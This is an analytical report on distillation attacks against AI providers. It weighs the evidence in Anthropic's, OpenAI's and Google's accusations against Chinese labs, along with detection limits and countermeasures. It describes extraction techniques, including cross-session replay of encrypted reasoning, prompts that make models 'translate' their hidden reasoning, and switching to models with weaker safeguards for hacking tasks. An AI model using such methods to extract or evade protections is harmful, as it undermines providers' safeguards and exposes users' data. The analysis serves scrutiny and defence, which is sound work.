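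Other providers may have seen the same people. Anthropic said industry partners confirmed some of its attributions, and NSA, CISA and FBI urge model companies, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare what they see. If OpenAI independently traced a group of accounts to the same company, that would add a lot to Anthropic's finding, but it would add much less if OpenAI had started from a list of suspicious addresses that Anthropic sent it. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that antitrust and privacy law may keep companies from cooperating, and criticises the House bill on model extraction for not addressing this.

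The main weakness of attribution is that one pool of accounts can serve several customers. Anthropic reported that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests. Qian argues that Chinese laboratories are a handful of customers in a much larger reseller market, which Anthropic and the White House mistake for something the laboratories designed for harvesting.

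Suppose a pool sends Claude a million requests, of which 600,000 come from the invented company Lantern, 250,000 from a second company and the rest from programmers. If the provider finds Lantern's name in the metadata and attributes the whole pool to it, it overstates Lantern's harvesting by two-thirds. If Lantern's requests share a fixed template, counting only the requests that contain it helps the provider avoid this mistake. Anthropic's September report gives totals for five of the seven companies it names but does not explain how it divided the traffic of shared pools.

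Identifying the software that runs a pool of accounts is not enough to show who is behind it either. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) is about identifying the dispatcher, the program that spreads requests over accounts. But of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 used the same open-source program, OneAPI, or software derived from it, so recognising that program would still leave a large part of the market to search.

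The content of a request can also mislead investigators. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. These requests named the customers' employers and projects, so an investigator who relied on the text alone would have blamed people who did not know they were using Claude.

### What providers cannot see

Relays also make harvesting itself hard to spot, because the requests come from real people with real problems. Khilar calculates that each account in the relay Anthropic attributed to Moonshot sent only about six requests a day. In the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, each account sent several hundred a day, and the campaign used one fixed prompt. If a relay's requests cover the same mixture of subjects as ordinary users' requests, no method based only on requests can tell the two apart. Khilar proved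 this mathematically but did not simulate a relay, and real relays may leave other traces, such as several people's conversations in one account.

Cloud platforms also make harvesting harder to detect. Anthropic found that proxy networks spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' clouds. When a campaign is split this way, the model's developer may see only part of it, or see two small campaigns that seem unrelated. Services that combine access to many models can also remove identifying information before a request reaches the developer. CyberInsider, reporting on the agencies' advisory, describes automatic metadata removal and systems that switch routes when a provider blocks one.

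Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their requests and replies. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it cannot later compare thousands of them to recognise a campaign.

In May 2026, in a case that did not involve distillation, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform hid the content of their work by using a zero-retention service. Anthropic learned about the platform partly because its developers used Claude to build it, through accounts outside that service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-retention contracts.

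Providers can report only the harvesting they detect, and they detect large, repetitive campaigns more easily than careful ones. The published totals may therefore leave out a lot of harvesting, even if some also include requests that had another purpose.

Khilar suggests a more active test, in which the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that shifted its work in response, but it also flagged honest teams with a backup system in 82 to 98% of runs. It took twelve weeks, during which honest customers in the group had worse service.

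### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

The simplest response is to ban the accounts. Anthropic says it tries to attribute a whole network before it acts, so that it can remove the accounts together. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. According to Qian, suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours.

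Identity checks are meant to make new accounts harder to open. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some customers for an official photo ID and a live picture of their face. It does this when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This is a sensible response to the base-rate problem, because an honest customer whom the classifier flags by mistake can clear it up in a few minutes.

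Osawa, in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, reports that Anthropic's ID checks threaten Chinese start-ups that had come to depend on Claude. The start-ups were breaking Anthropic's rules, but most had presumably never harvested anything. Qian warns that suppliers recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks for strangers, and that criminals can later reuse the recruits' faces and documents for fraud. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the newsletter The Batch, argues that restrictions can fail to stop determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers.

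Providers can also make answers less useful for training. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is also why Google stopped showing Gemini's. Hiding the reasoning takes away one way for users to check how the model reached its answer. A newer Anthropic protection, called preserved thinking, stops new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to a piece of reasoning. Harvesters made such edits to get Claude to reveal its reasoning, but honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten them.

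NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a further step, which is to alter the answers subtly when a provider suspects harvesting. Researchers have developed several ways to do this. In antidistillation sampling, which *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines, the teacher model favours words that would make a student model worse. If q(v) is the teacher's usual probability for the next token v, the altered probability is proportional to

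$$q(v)^{1/T}\,e^{\lambda\,d(v)}$$

Here d(v) is an estimate of how much the token would harm a student trained on it, which the provider calculates with a small stand-in student. T is the teacher's ordinary sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, and λ sets the strength of the effect. When λ is zero, the teacher writes as usual. As λ rises, the student learns less, but the teacher also makes more mistakes. In tests on school-level mathematics problems, reducing the student's accuracy by about 40% also reduced the teacher's by 20%, a loss few paying customers would accept.

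The altered text can also look strange. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical reasoning, nonsense words and endless repetition, and that text from a rival method changed subject abruptly. The paper proposes a method that keeps the text coherent. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes only the style. In one version, the teacher must reason without going back to correct itself, which would keep the student from picking up the habit of checking its own work. In another, the teacher discusses something irrelevant, such as cooking or the weather, before solving the problem.

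It is unclear how well any of this would work against a determined company. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that researchers usually test a defence against a student model that trains on every answer equally, but a real harvester can discard the bad ones. The agencies also report that Chinese companies check the answers they collect for signs of tampering.

*DistillGuard* (2026) compares nine defences that change a model's output and finds none that is effective and does little harm to honest users. The qualities that make an answer useful to a customer, such as clarity, correctness and good explanation, also make it useful for training. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) makes a similar criticism of altered answers. It also discusses watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider hides in its model's text and can later look for in another model. A watermark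 can help prove that distillation took place but does not prevent it.

Because of the base-rate problem, altering answers is a particularly bad way to respond to flagged accounts. In the example above, a provider that gave worse answers to every flagged account would give them to 95 harvesters and about 1,000 honest customers. The harvesters test for tampering and can move to other accounts. An honest customer is less likely to suspect anything and may use a wrong answer in a medical summary or a piece of software. Altering answers makes more sense when the provider is almost certain that a linked group of accounts is harvesting, but it could simply ban that group.

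Detection across thousands of accounts is costly and harvesters adapt to it, so *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) also considers measures that would work without detection. But imperfect detection may still be useful. Khilar trained a small student model on the data from each simulated campaign, and the campaigns that escaped every detector improved it at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did. To look like ordinary users, they had to use many of their requests on questions that taught the student little. The test covered one very small model and one mathematics benchmark. A company that relays its own customers' requests would not face this limit, because it has a steady supply of real questions that are also useful for training.

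## What has Anthropic reported about Chinese AI companies?

In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of harvesting Claude's answers. A public post in February covered three of them, a letter to US officials in June covered one, and a report in September covered all seven. The reported total rose from about 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September, but this is a poor measure of growth because Anthropic counted over different periods for different companies and gave no period in February.

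### February 2026: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In February, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies used about 24,000 accounts in total, an average of roughly 690 exchanges per account. Moonshot's average was much higher because it used only "hundreds" of accounts. Even with 999 accounts, it would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges on each. Outsiders cannot calculate a daily rate without dates for the exchanges.

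MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at programming and at using software tools. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and said this let it follow the process from data collection to launch. Anthropic did not name the model, but Latent Space, an AI newsletter, presumed it was MiniMax's M2.5. The published evidence is good that MiniMax controlled the accounts (step 1) but weaker that it trained a particular model on the answers (step 3), since it may not have used what it collected.

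Moonshot's requests were broader, covering programming, data analysis, image interpretation, and agents that operate a computer by themselves. It spread them over several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Later it concentrated on reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces. This suggests that Moonshot wanted the material for training, because a company that only wanted working code would have little use for the traces. Anthropic again named no model.

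DeepSeek's share was only about 1% of the total. Even that could matter, since Yu and colleagues improved small models at mathematics with about 22,000 reasoning traces. Latent Space suggested that DeepSeek had probably done most of its collecting earlier, for V3 and R1, or was better at hiding it. DeepSeek asked Claude for reasoning, for grades, and for "censorship-safe" ways to answer questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the "censorship-safe" answers to teach its own models to steer away from banned subjects. If so, it was using them to comply with Chinese censorship rather than to make its models more capable, but this does not show that an official asked it to.

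None of the three companies had responded when Latent Space wrote about the accusations.

Anthropic also claimed that these Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models (step 4), but it published no measurement to support this.

### June 2026: the letter about Alibaba

The second accusation became public through journalists who had seen a private letter. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote it on 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026) reported its contents for Reuters two weeks later in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, that the letter also went to White House officials.

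Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account each day. Anthropic called it "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (Quartz, 2026). The operators mainly targeted Claude's abilities in software engineering and long autonomous tasks.

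The news reports do not mention how Anthropic linked the accounts to Alibaba, and an Anthropic spokesperson declined to discuss specifics with Bloomberg. In June, the public had a precise count and a named company, but much less basis for judging the claim than in February, when Anthropic had at least listed its kinds of evidence.

Press coverage also garbled one part of the charge. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* states that the campaign was meant to give Qwen capabilities from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not available to the general public. Freifeld wrote instead that distillation in general could help China reach Mythos Preview's level sooner. Freifeld's version fits better with Anthropic's September statement that it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview.

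Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, "had no comment" for Bloomberg, and did not answer the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian attributed the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance and pointed out that distillation is a common technique. Both points may be true, but neither is evidence of whether Alibaba ran the accounts.

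Anthropic did have something to gain in Washington, since Heck's letter asked Congress for tighter limits on chip exports and for penalties on companies that distil American models without permission. Its commercial interest is less obvious. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, told Fortune (2026) that the affair could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt that it can protect its profits from imitators. He expected the doubts to dominate, which would have given Anthropic a financial reason to play the problem down.

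### September 2026: counts for five companies

The September report gives totals for five companies. In the daily averages below, "between May and July" is taken to mean all 92 days of those months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
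| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek sent more than three times as many exchanges per day as Moonshot, although Moonshot's total was higher. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have needed only about four hours to pass the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic does not explain why it counted only two weeks of DeepSeek's exchanges. DeepSeek may have stopped, or Anthropic may have had good data only for those days.

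Anthropic's account of Alibaba is the most complete. It reports that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before its final answer. A program could then extract the tagged text and turn it into examples for supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning came from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, part of one of the more capable lines of Claude models. Anthropic says Alibaba used this reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

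The charge against Alibaba therefore covers steps 1 to 3, and it is the only one where Anthropic names the model versions it says were trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not say how it knows this, or which months' data went into which version. It also says the data improved the models' reasoning, which is step 4, but gives no test scores.

Alibaba's staff also used Claude for ordinary engineering and research, such as building practice environments for reinforcement learning and studying model designs. Anthropic describes the 151 million exchanges as distillation but does not explain how it separated them from this other work.

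### Alibaba's two sets of figures

Public documents do not explain how the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fit with the 151 million in the September report. The two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June. At the letter's average rate, Alibaba would have sent about 23 million exchanges in those 36 days. That would leave 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.3 million a day, which is three and a half times the earlier rate.

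Such a jump is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. If it happened, about 85% of the harvesting in the September total took place after the period the letter covered, and much of it after the accusation had appeared in the news. But Anthropic may also have discovered more of the earlier traffic after writing the letter, or started counting requests it had previously left out. The September report does not mention the earlier figure.

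The numbers of accounts are harder to reconcile. In June Anthropic counted almost 25,000. In September it described two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 accounts and the second of unstated size. It also said peak traffic came from just over 3,500 accounts. The second pool may have held the other 20,000, or the June figure may have included many accounts that Anthropic had banned and Alibaba had replaced.

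The average number of exchanges per account also went from about 26 a day in the letter to about 860 a day at the peak. A busy programmer could easily exceed 26, because a programming tool may send Claude dozens of requests to complete one task. The higher figure is about one request every 100 seconds, day and night. Capping each account's usage would hinder a campaign at the higher rate but do almost nothing against one at the lower rate, so other providers would benefit from knowing which description is more accurate.

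### Customers who received Claude without knowing it

Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained some of Claude's answers by relaying their own customers' requests to it. For instance, when a customer sent a question to Moonshot's Kimi model, Moonshot passed it to Claude through a fraudulent account and showed the customer Claude's answer as if Kimi had written it. If Moonshot saved a copy of the answer, it also had a training example.

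In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is about 30,000 requests a day, or roughly six per account, as Khilar calculated. If the relay had run at that rate from May to July, it would have produced about 2.8 million exchanges, or 12% of Moonshot's total. The rest must have come from larger relays or other methods, but Anthropic does not give a breakdown.

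A company that is short of computing power, or that wants its product to look better than it is, might relay requests to Claude and keep nothing, so a relay does not prove harvesting. But Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and built a program to extract Claude's reasoning from them for training. That allegation reaches step 3, though Anthropic does not say which Kimi model Moonshot trained.

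Moonshot obtained Claude's reasoning by exploiting a feature meant to protect it. Anthropic sends API customers a "thinking signature" instead of the raw reasoning trace. The signature is a coded reference that Anthropic's servers can use to look up the trace when the conversation continues. Moonshot saved the signature, inserted it into a new conversation and persuaded Claude to write out the full trace. Anthropic calls this a cross-session replay attack and says DeepSeek used it too. Another company, which Anthropic does not name, got Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

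DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text showing that a customer was using its model inside a coding harness, a program such as Claude Code or OpenCode that lets a model read files and run commands. It then relayed some of these customers' requests to Opus. DeepSeek was thus selecting programming sessions, its most valuable traffic for training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, like Moonshot, collected the exchanges for training, but does not name a model trained on them. It also does not say how many accounts DeepSeek used or how many of the 12.1 million exchanges came from the relay.

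The customers' private data went to Anthropic along with their questions. One employee of a Chinese technology company, who thought they were using DeepSeek, sent Claude the full specifications of the company's main AI programme. An engineer using Kimi exposed working passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies. Some of the relayed requests came from people who appeared to work for armies or police forces, but they received Claude's answers, not the output of a model trained on those answers.

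Anthropic describes the forwarding as silent but says it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, said in an interview that the same conduct by an American company "would be a large privacy scandal".

Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside business hours, according to *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of its architecture. That does not address Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed user requests through Claude, since both could be true.

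### Xiaomi's saved sessions

The smartphone maker Xiaomi also used its customers' work, but its own MiMo models answered the customers. Xiaomi saved the sessions and later sent them through Claude to produce new training data, so the customers never saw Claude's answers. Xiaomi could do this in bulk at any time, whereas a relay has to respond while the customer waits.

Claude used the saved material to reconstruct the programming environments the customers had been working in, turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges, and judge the quality of some answers. It also wrote entirely artificial conversations, supplying both the developer's and the model's messages. Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts in 20 days, or about 13 per account per day.

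Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi launched and then extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to attract international developers whose sessions it could use. Its evidence is that most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. This is weak evidence of motive, because AI companies often give new models away for a while to win customers, and Xiaomi may have thought of using the sessions only after it had them.

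According to Anthropic, Xiaomi intended the data for future models. The charge covers steps 1 and 2 and preparations for step 3, but does not establish that Xiaomi has trained a model on the data. Many of the sessions had passed through routing services, which let developers choose among many companies' models and are popular in the United States and Europe. The sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, although Anthropic found no indication that Americans' data was exposed. Xiaomi did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which was also sent outside business hours.

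### Zhipu's cleaning program and its search for hacking skills

Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, used far fewer accounts than the others. Over ten days in June, it rotated through 273 accounts to collect reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. It then sent the traces back to Claude, which cleaned them up for training GLM models. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning program. If they all went through those 273 accounts over the ten days, each account averaged about 280 a day.

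Anthropic also attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days and said that most of these were for cleaning. The program Anthropic counted handled only about a quarter of them, so either Zhipu must have done a lot of cleaning elsewhere, or else Anthropic uses "cleaning" more broadly in one place than in the other. Cleaning an existing trace does not add a new one to the collection, so Zhipu's total of 3.4 million exchanges may represent a much smaller number of separate training examples.

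Zhipu's other alleged target was hacking skill. Before it released GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public lists of software flaws into practice challenges that require a model to break into a system. They first tried to get Fable, then the strongest Claude model open to the public, to solve them. That failed because of Fable's safeguards, so Zhipu's staff switched to another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic says they switched expressly because they considered the safeguards on those two models weaker than Fable's.

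CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that a US government centre later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable at cyber tasks of any open-weight model released by then. This is consistent with successful distillation, but a model can also learn to hack from public material and its own practice. Most of the alleged answers for GLM-5.3 came from the other company's model, so they would not be evidence of what Claude contributed.

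Anthropic says Zhipu trained its GLM models on the cleaned traces but does not name a version. It says only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's other outputs throughout its training process. The case for step 3 is therefore weaker for Zhipu than for Alibaba. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusations in October.

### SenseTime's purchases and MiniMax's alleged reseller

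The September report gives no exchange counts, dates or numbers of accounts for SenseTime or MiniMax.

SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that logged what users did. Step 1 does not apply in its usual form here, because the accounts were not SenseTime's and the people using them had their own purposes. Steps 2 and 3 are better supported than usual, because SenseTime also used Claude to build and run the training. But Anthropic did not identify the model being trained or say whether SenseTime ever released it.

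MiniMax allegedly runs a reseller through a shell company that does not disclose its owner. The reseller sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and offers no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax set up the reseller to collect exchanges for training.

The selection of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. People in China can buy Chinese models directly and cheaply, so any reseller there has a commercial reason to focus on the American models that customers cannot otherwise get. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but a company might hide such a business simply because it breaks Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. Records of MiniMax saving customers' conversations, or training on them, would settle the matter, but Anthropic published none. It also did not name the shell company or the service, so journalists cannot look up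 the company's owners or try the product. If the allegation is true, it supports an indirect form of step 1 and leaves step 2 as an inference.

The Bloomberg story includes no response from SenseTime, MiniMax, Alibaba or Zhipu to the September charges. The day after the report appeared, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said she was not familiar with the details but that China opposed distortions and smears, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic指中國AI公司蒸餾攻擊 敏感資料也送交 北京反駁報告*.

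### What Anthropic published and what it kept

Anthropic stated in September that it attributed the campaigns to specific companies "with high confidence". It described its general methods but did not give separate grounds for each attribution. In February it had given at least a sentence on the grounds for each company, such as the metadata that matched Moonshot's senior staff.

Some details suggest Anthropic had unusually good information. A provider that sees only incoming requests would not normally know how DeepSeek sorted its customers or why Zhipu's staff changed targets. Anthropic does not explain how it found out. One possible source is the companies' own use of Claude for engineering, since Alibaba and SenseTime both built parts of their training systems with Claude.

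Anthropic published a few sample prompts but withheld the rest, along with the logs and account records. The logs contain private conversations, and detailed evidence would show harvesters what to hide. But for a network of fake dating apps, the same report lists technical details that outsiders can check: web domains, a server address and the technical names of two of the apps. The distillation chapter has no comparable list for any of the seven companies.

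Even the dates of Moonshot's ten-day relay would have allowed a business that had saved Kimi's replies from those days to compare them with replies from Claude and from Kimi, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested resellers. A match with Claude would have been independent evidence for one of the report's most serious claims.

Anthropic's disclosures also do not show that any of the companies harvested answers on a government's orders, which would bear on step 5. The closest they come is the February post's reference to laboratories "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party". Anthropic did not say which laboratories it meant or give evidence of control.

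### October 2026: a reported fall in harvesting

A month after the long report, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, new protections had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a narrower claim, that the same reduction applied to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The difference matters because a company that can no longer get Claude's reasoning may still collect its final answers, the grades it gives or the practice tasks it writes.

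CNN Chile reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours. On 24 September it began charging for certain blocked requests so that repeated attempts would cost money. It acknowledged that its filters can block legitimate requests, at a rate below 0.1%, and that some developers had to update their software.

The reported fall covers extraction that Anthropic could measure on its own platform, so it may leave out traffic through other companies' clouds. Extraction that got past the new filters might also have gone uncounted. Anthropic said it expected the contest to continue and had not yet seen a very sophisticated, sustained attempt to get round the new defences.

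## What have OpenAI, Microsoft and Google reported?

OpenAI accused Chinese developers of distillation a year before Anthropic did, but it has published far fewer numbers. Google has published one large count without saying who was responsible, and Microsoft's role is known mainly from press reports.

### January 2025: the first claims about DeepSeek

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "aware of and reviewing" signs that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" based its work on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). In another statement that day, which did not mention DeepSeek, OpenAI said that companies based in China, "and others", were constantly trying to distil leading American models, as quoted in the Zimbabwe Independent's *Chinese firms ‘distilling’ US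 AI models to create rival products, warns OpenAI*.

OpenAI held the logs, yet these statements were weaker than David Sacks's claim at the time that there was "substantial evidence". Later accounts have also stated the claim more strongly. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, states that OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed R1 had been partly trained on ChatGPT.

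Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw people with alleged ties to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024, according to press reports recounted by Just Security. The two companies then investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly extracted the data to create R1, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

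The timing is consistent with the claim, since OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. But "large volumes" is vague, and any API customer may have an ordinary reason to download a lot of text. Outsiders could not judge the claim without knowing how many accounts were involved and on what grounds they were linked to DeepSeek.

Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, pointed out that o1's visible answers were laid out step by step, so they might have been enough to help train a rival even though OpenAI hid the full reasoning. She also noted that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data. OpenAI could be right about who sent the requests (step 1) but unable to show that the answers were used to train R1 (step 3).

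In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. American industry leaders had told the committee that DeepSeek employees used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts for leading American models, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. That is far fewer than the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first disclosure, but if they were API accounts, they could still have been enough to collect a large amount of output. The committee endorsed the claim that DeepSeek had distilled American models, but this adds little evidence if the committee relied on what the companies had told it.

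### OpenAI's memo to Congress

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the same committee a memo with a firmer accusation. It said it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways round its access restrictions. It said they reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers" (intermediaries that hide where a request comes from) and other masked routes. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect American models' answers for distillation. The News, a Pakistani newspaper that carried Reuters' report, quotes both passages and adds that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond.

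The memo is much more specific than the statements of January 2025. It links the accounts to employees and describes what they were doing, which is relevant to step 1, and it says the purpose of their code was distillation, which is relevant to step 2. But the passages that Reuters quotes give no number of accounts, requests or tokens, so they do not show whether the code was run briefly as a trial or for months as a campaign.

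They also do not explain how OpenAI learned about the code. The program was meant to reach "US AI models", not only OpenAI's, and a provider's logs would not normally show how a customer collects answers from other companies. DeepSeek's engineers may have asked ChatGPT to help write the program, as SenseTime's staff did with Claude. That would be good evidence, because OpenAI would have seen the code itself. The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI inferred the program's existence from traffic patterns.

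OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of using distillation to train the next version of R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026). This accusation reaches step 3, but the model had not yet been released, so outsiders could not examine it for signs of training on OpenAI's answers.

The memo also claims that distillation has moved beyond copying answers to pipelines with several stages. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* illustrates how one might begin. A developer uses a GPT model to write a first batch of artificial data, then uses that batch to build a small, specialised model for processing more data. The article notes that such processes obscure how much the original model contributed. They also make a provider's counts harder to interpret. If the small model then prepares a million training examples on the developer's own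 computers, OpenAI's logs include only the requests for the first batch.

According to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI told the committee that the activity it saw came mostly from China and occasionally from Russia, and that it had persisted despite efforts to crack down on offenders. This breakdown can only cover accounts whose origin OpenAI could identify. The true shares could be different, since the memo describes routes that hide the source.

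The memo is a public document, according to FDD, so anyone can check what OpenAI alleged. The logs behind it are not public.

In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the company's February letter when he explained how it detects distillation. Semafor reported that software and human reviewers look for users who score the models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of artificial training data. Scoring responses and generating training data can also be part of honest work, such as testing a customer-service chatbot.

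### Google's 100,000 prompts

Google published its findings on the same day as OpenAI's memo. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities, which the group considers intellectual property theft. The one case it describes in detail involved more than 100,000 prompts.

Gemini normally gives users a summary of its reasoning. In this case, the prompts instructed it to write its "thinking content" in the user's main language. Because the prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, Google concluded that someone was trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the attempt in real time and protected the full reasoning traces.

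The conclusion is plausible, but the instruction alone is weak evidence for it, because a company that shows Gemini's reasoning summaries to customers in Korea would also want them in Korean. The number and breadth of the prompts make training a more likely purpose. However, Google does not say how many accounts sent the 100,000 prompts or over what period, so they could represent an afternoon of automated work or a year of traffic.

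Google attributed the extraction attempts to researchers and private companies around the world. According to Newser's *What Happens When You Ask a Chatbot to Reveal Itself?*, Google named no company or country and declined to identify suspects when the story reached the press.

The omission is informative because Google says in the same report that hacking groups backed by China, Iran and North Korea used Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages or debug code. But it saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups and propaganda operations it tracks, and it attributed distillation to the private sector. Some of those companies could still have ties to a state, and Google may have suspicions it chose not to publish.

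Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's publication a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. That is a good reason to be careful with Google's claim that its defences worked, which outsiders cannot test. It casts less doubt on the attribution, since a company seeking sympathy in Washington would have gained more by blaming China.

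Google also mentions defences that can reduce the performance of a student model trained on Gemini's answers. It seems to have already adopted something like the altered responses that the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended seven months later. Google does not explain how these defences work or how often they affect honest customers.

### OpenAI's July campaign

In its next detailed disclosure, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators used much the same replay attack that Anthropic had described earlier that month. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that they took a block of encrypted reasoning from one conversation, inserted it into another and asked the model there to decrypt it. OpenAI's own system could read the block, so the operators did not have to break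 the encryption.

Independent researchers had found closely related weaknesses. In a paper dated 10 August, they described giving a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which then wrote it out in plain text. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and the attacks no longer worked by the time the companies had acknowledged the problem. OpenAI confirmed that the methods were real. The possibility of such leaks is the best-supported part of the disclosure because people without access to OpenAI's logs demonstrated it, but their tests are not evidence of who exploited the weakness.

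The tests also make the campaign harder to date. OpenAI first saw it on 1 July, at low volume, at about the time the researchers were testing its models. Some of the earliest suspicious requests could in principle have come from them or from others studying the same weakness. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know whether all the operators it saw belonged to a single actor.

The 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July came from more than 4,000 users. That is about four each over two days, far too few for a per-account limit to stop. The total is also small compared with Anthropic's figures for Alibaba, which imply about 200 times as many exchanges per day, although those figures cover all the harvesting Anthropic counted and OpenAI's cover only one pattern.

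According to The Tribune, OpenAI then traced related activity to more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July. Johnson says the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by that date. A climb from 4,000 to 15,000 in three days would mean that the campaign was growing very fast. If OpenAI instead found the other users by looking back through its logs, the campaign may have been that large for weeks.

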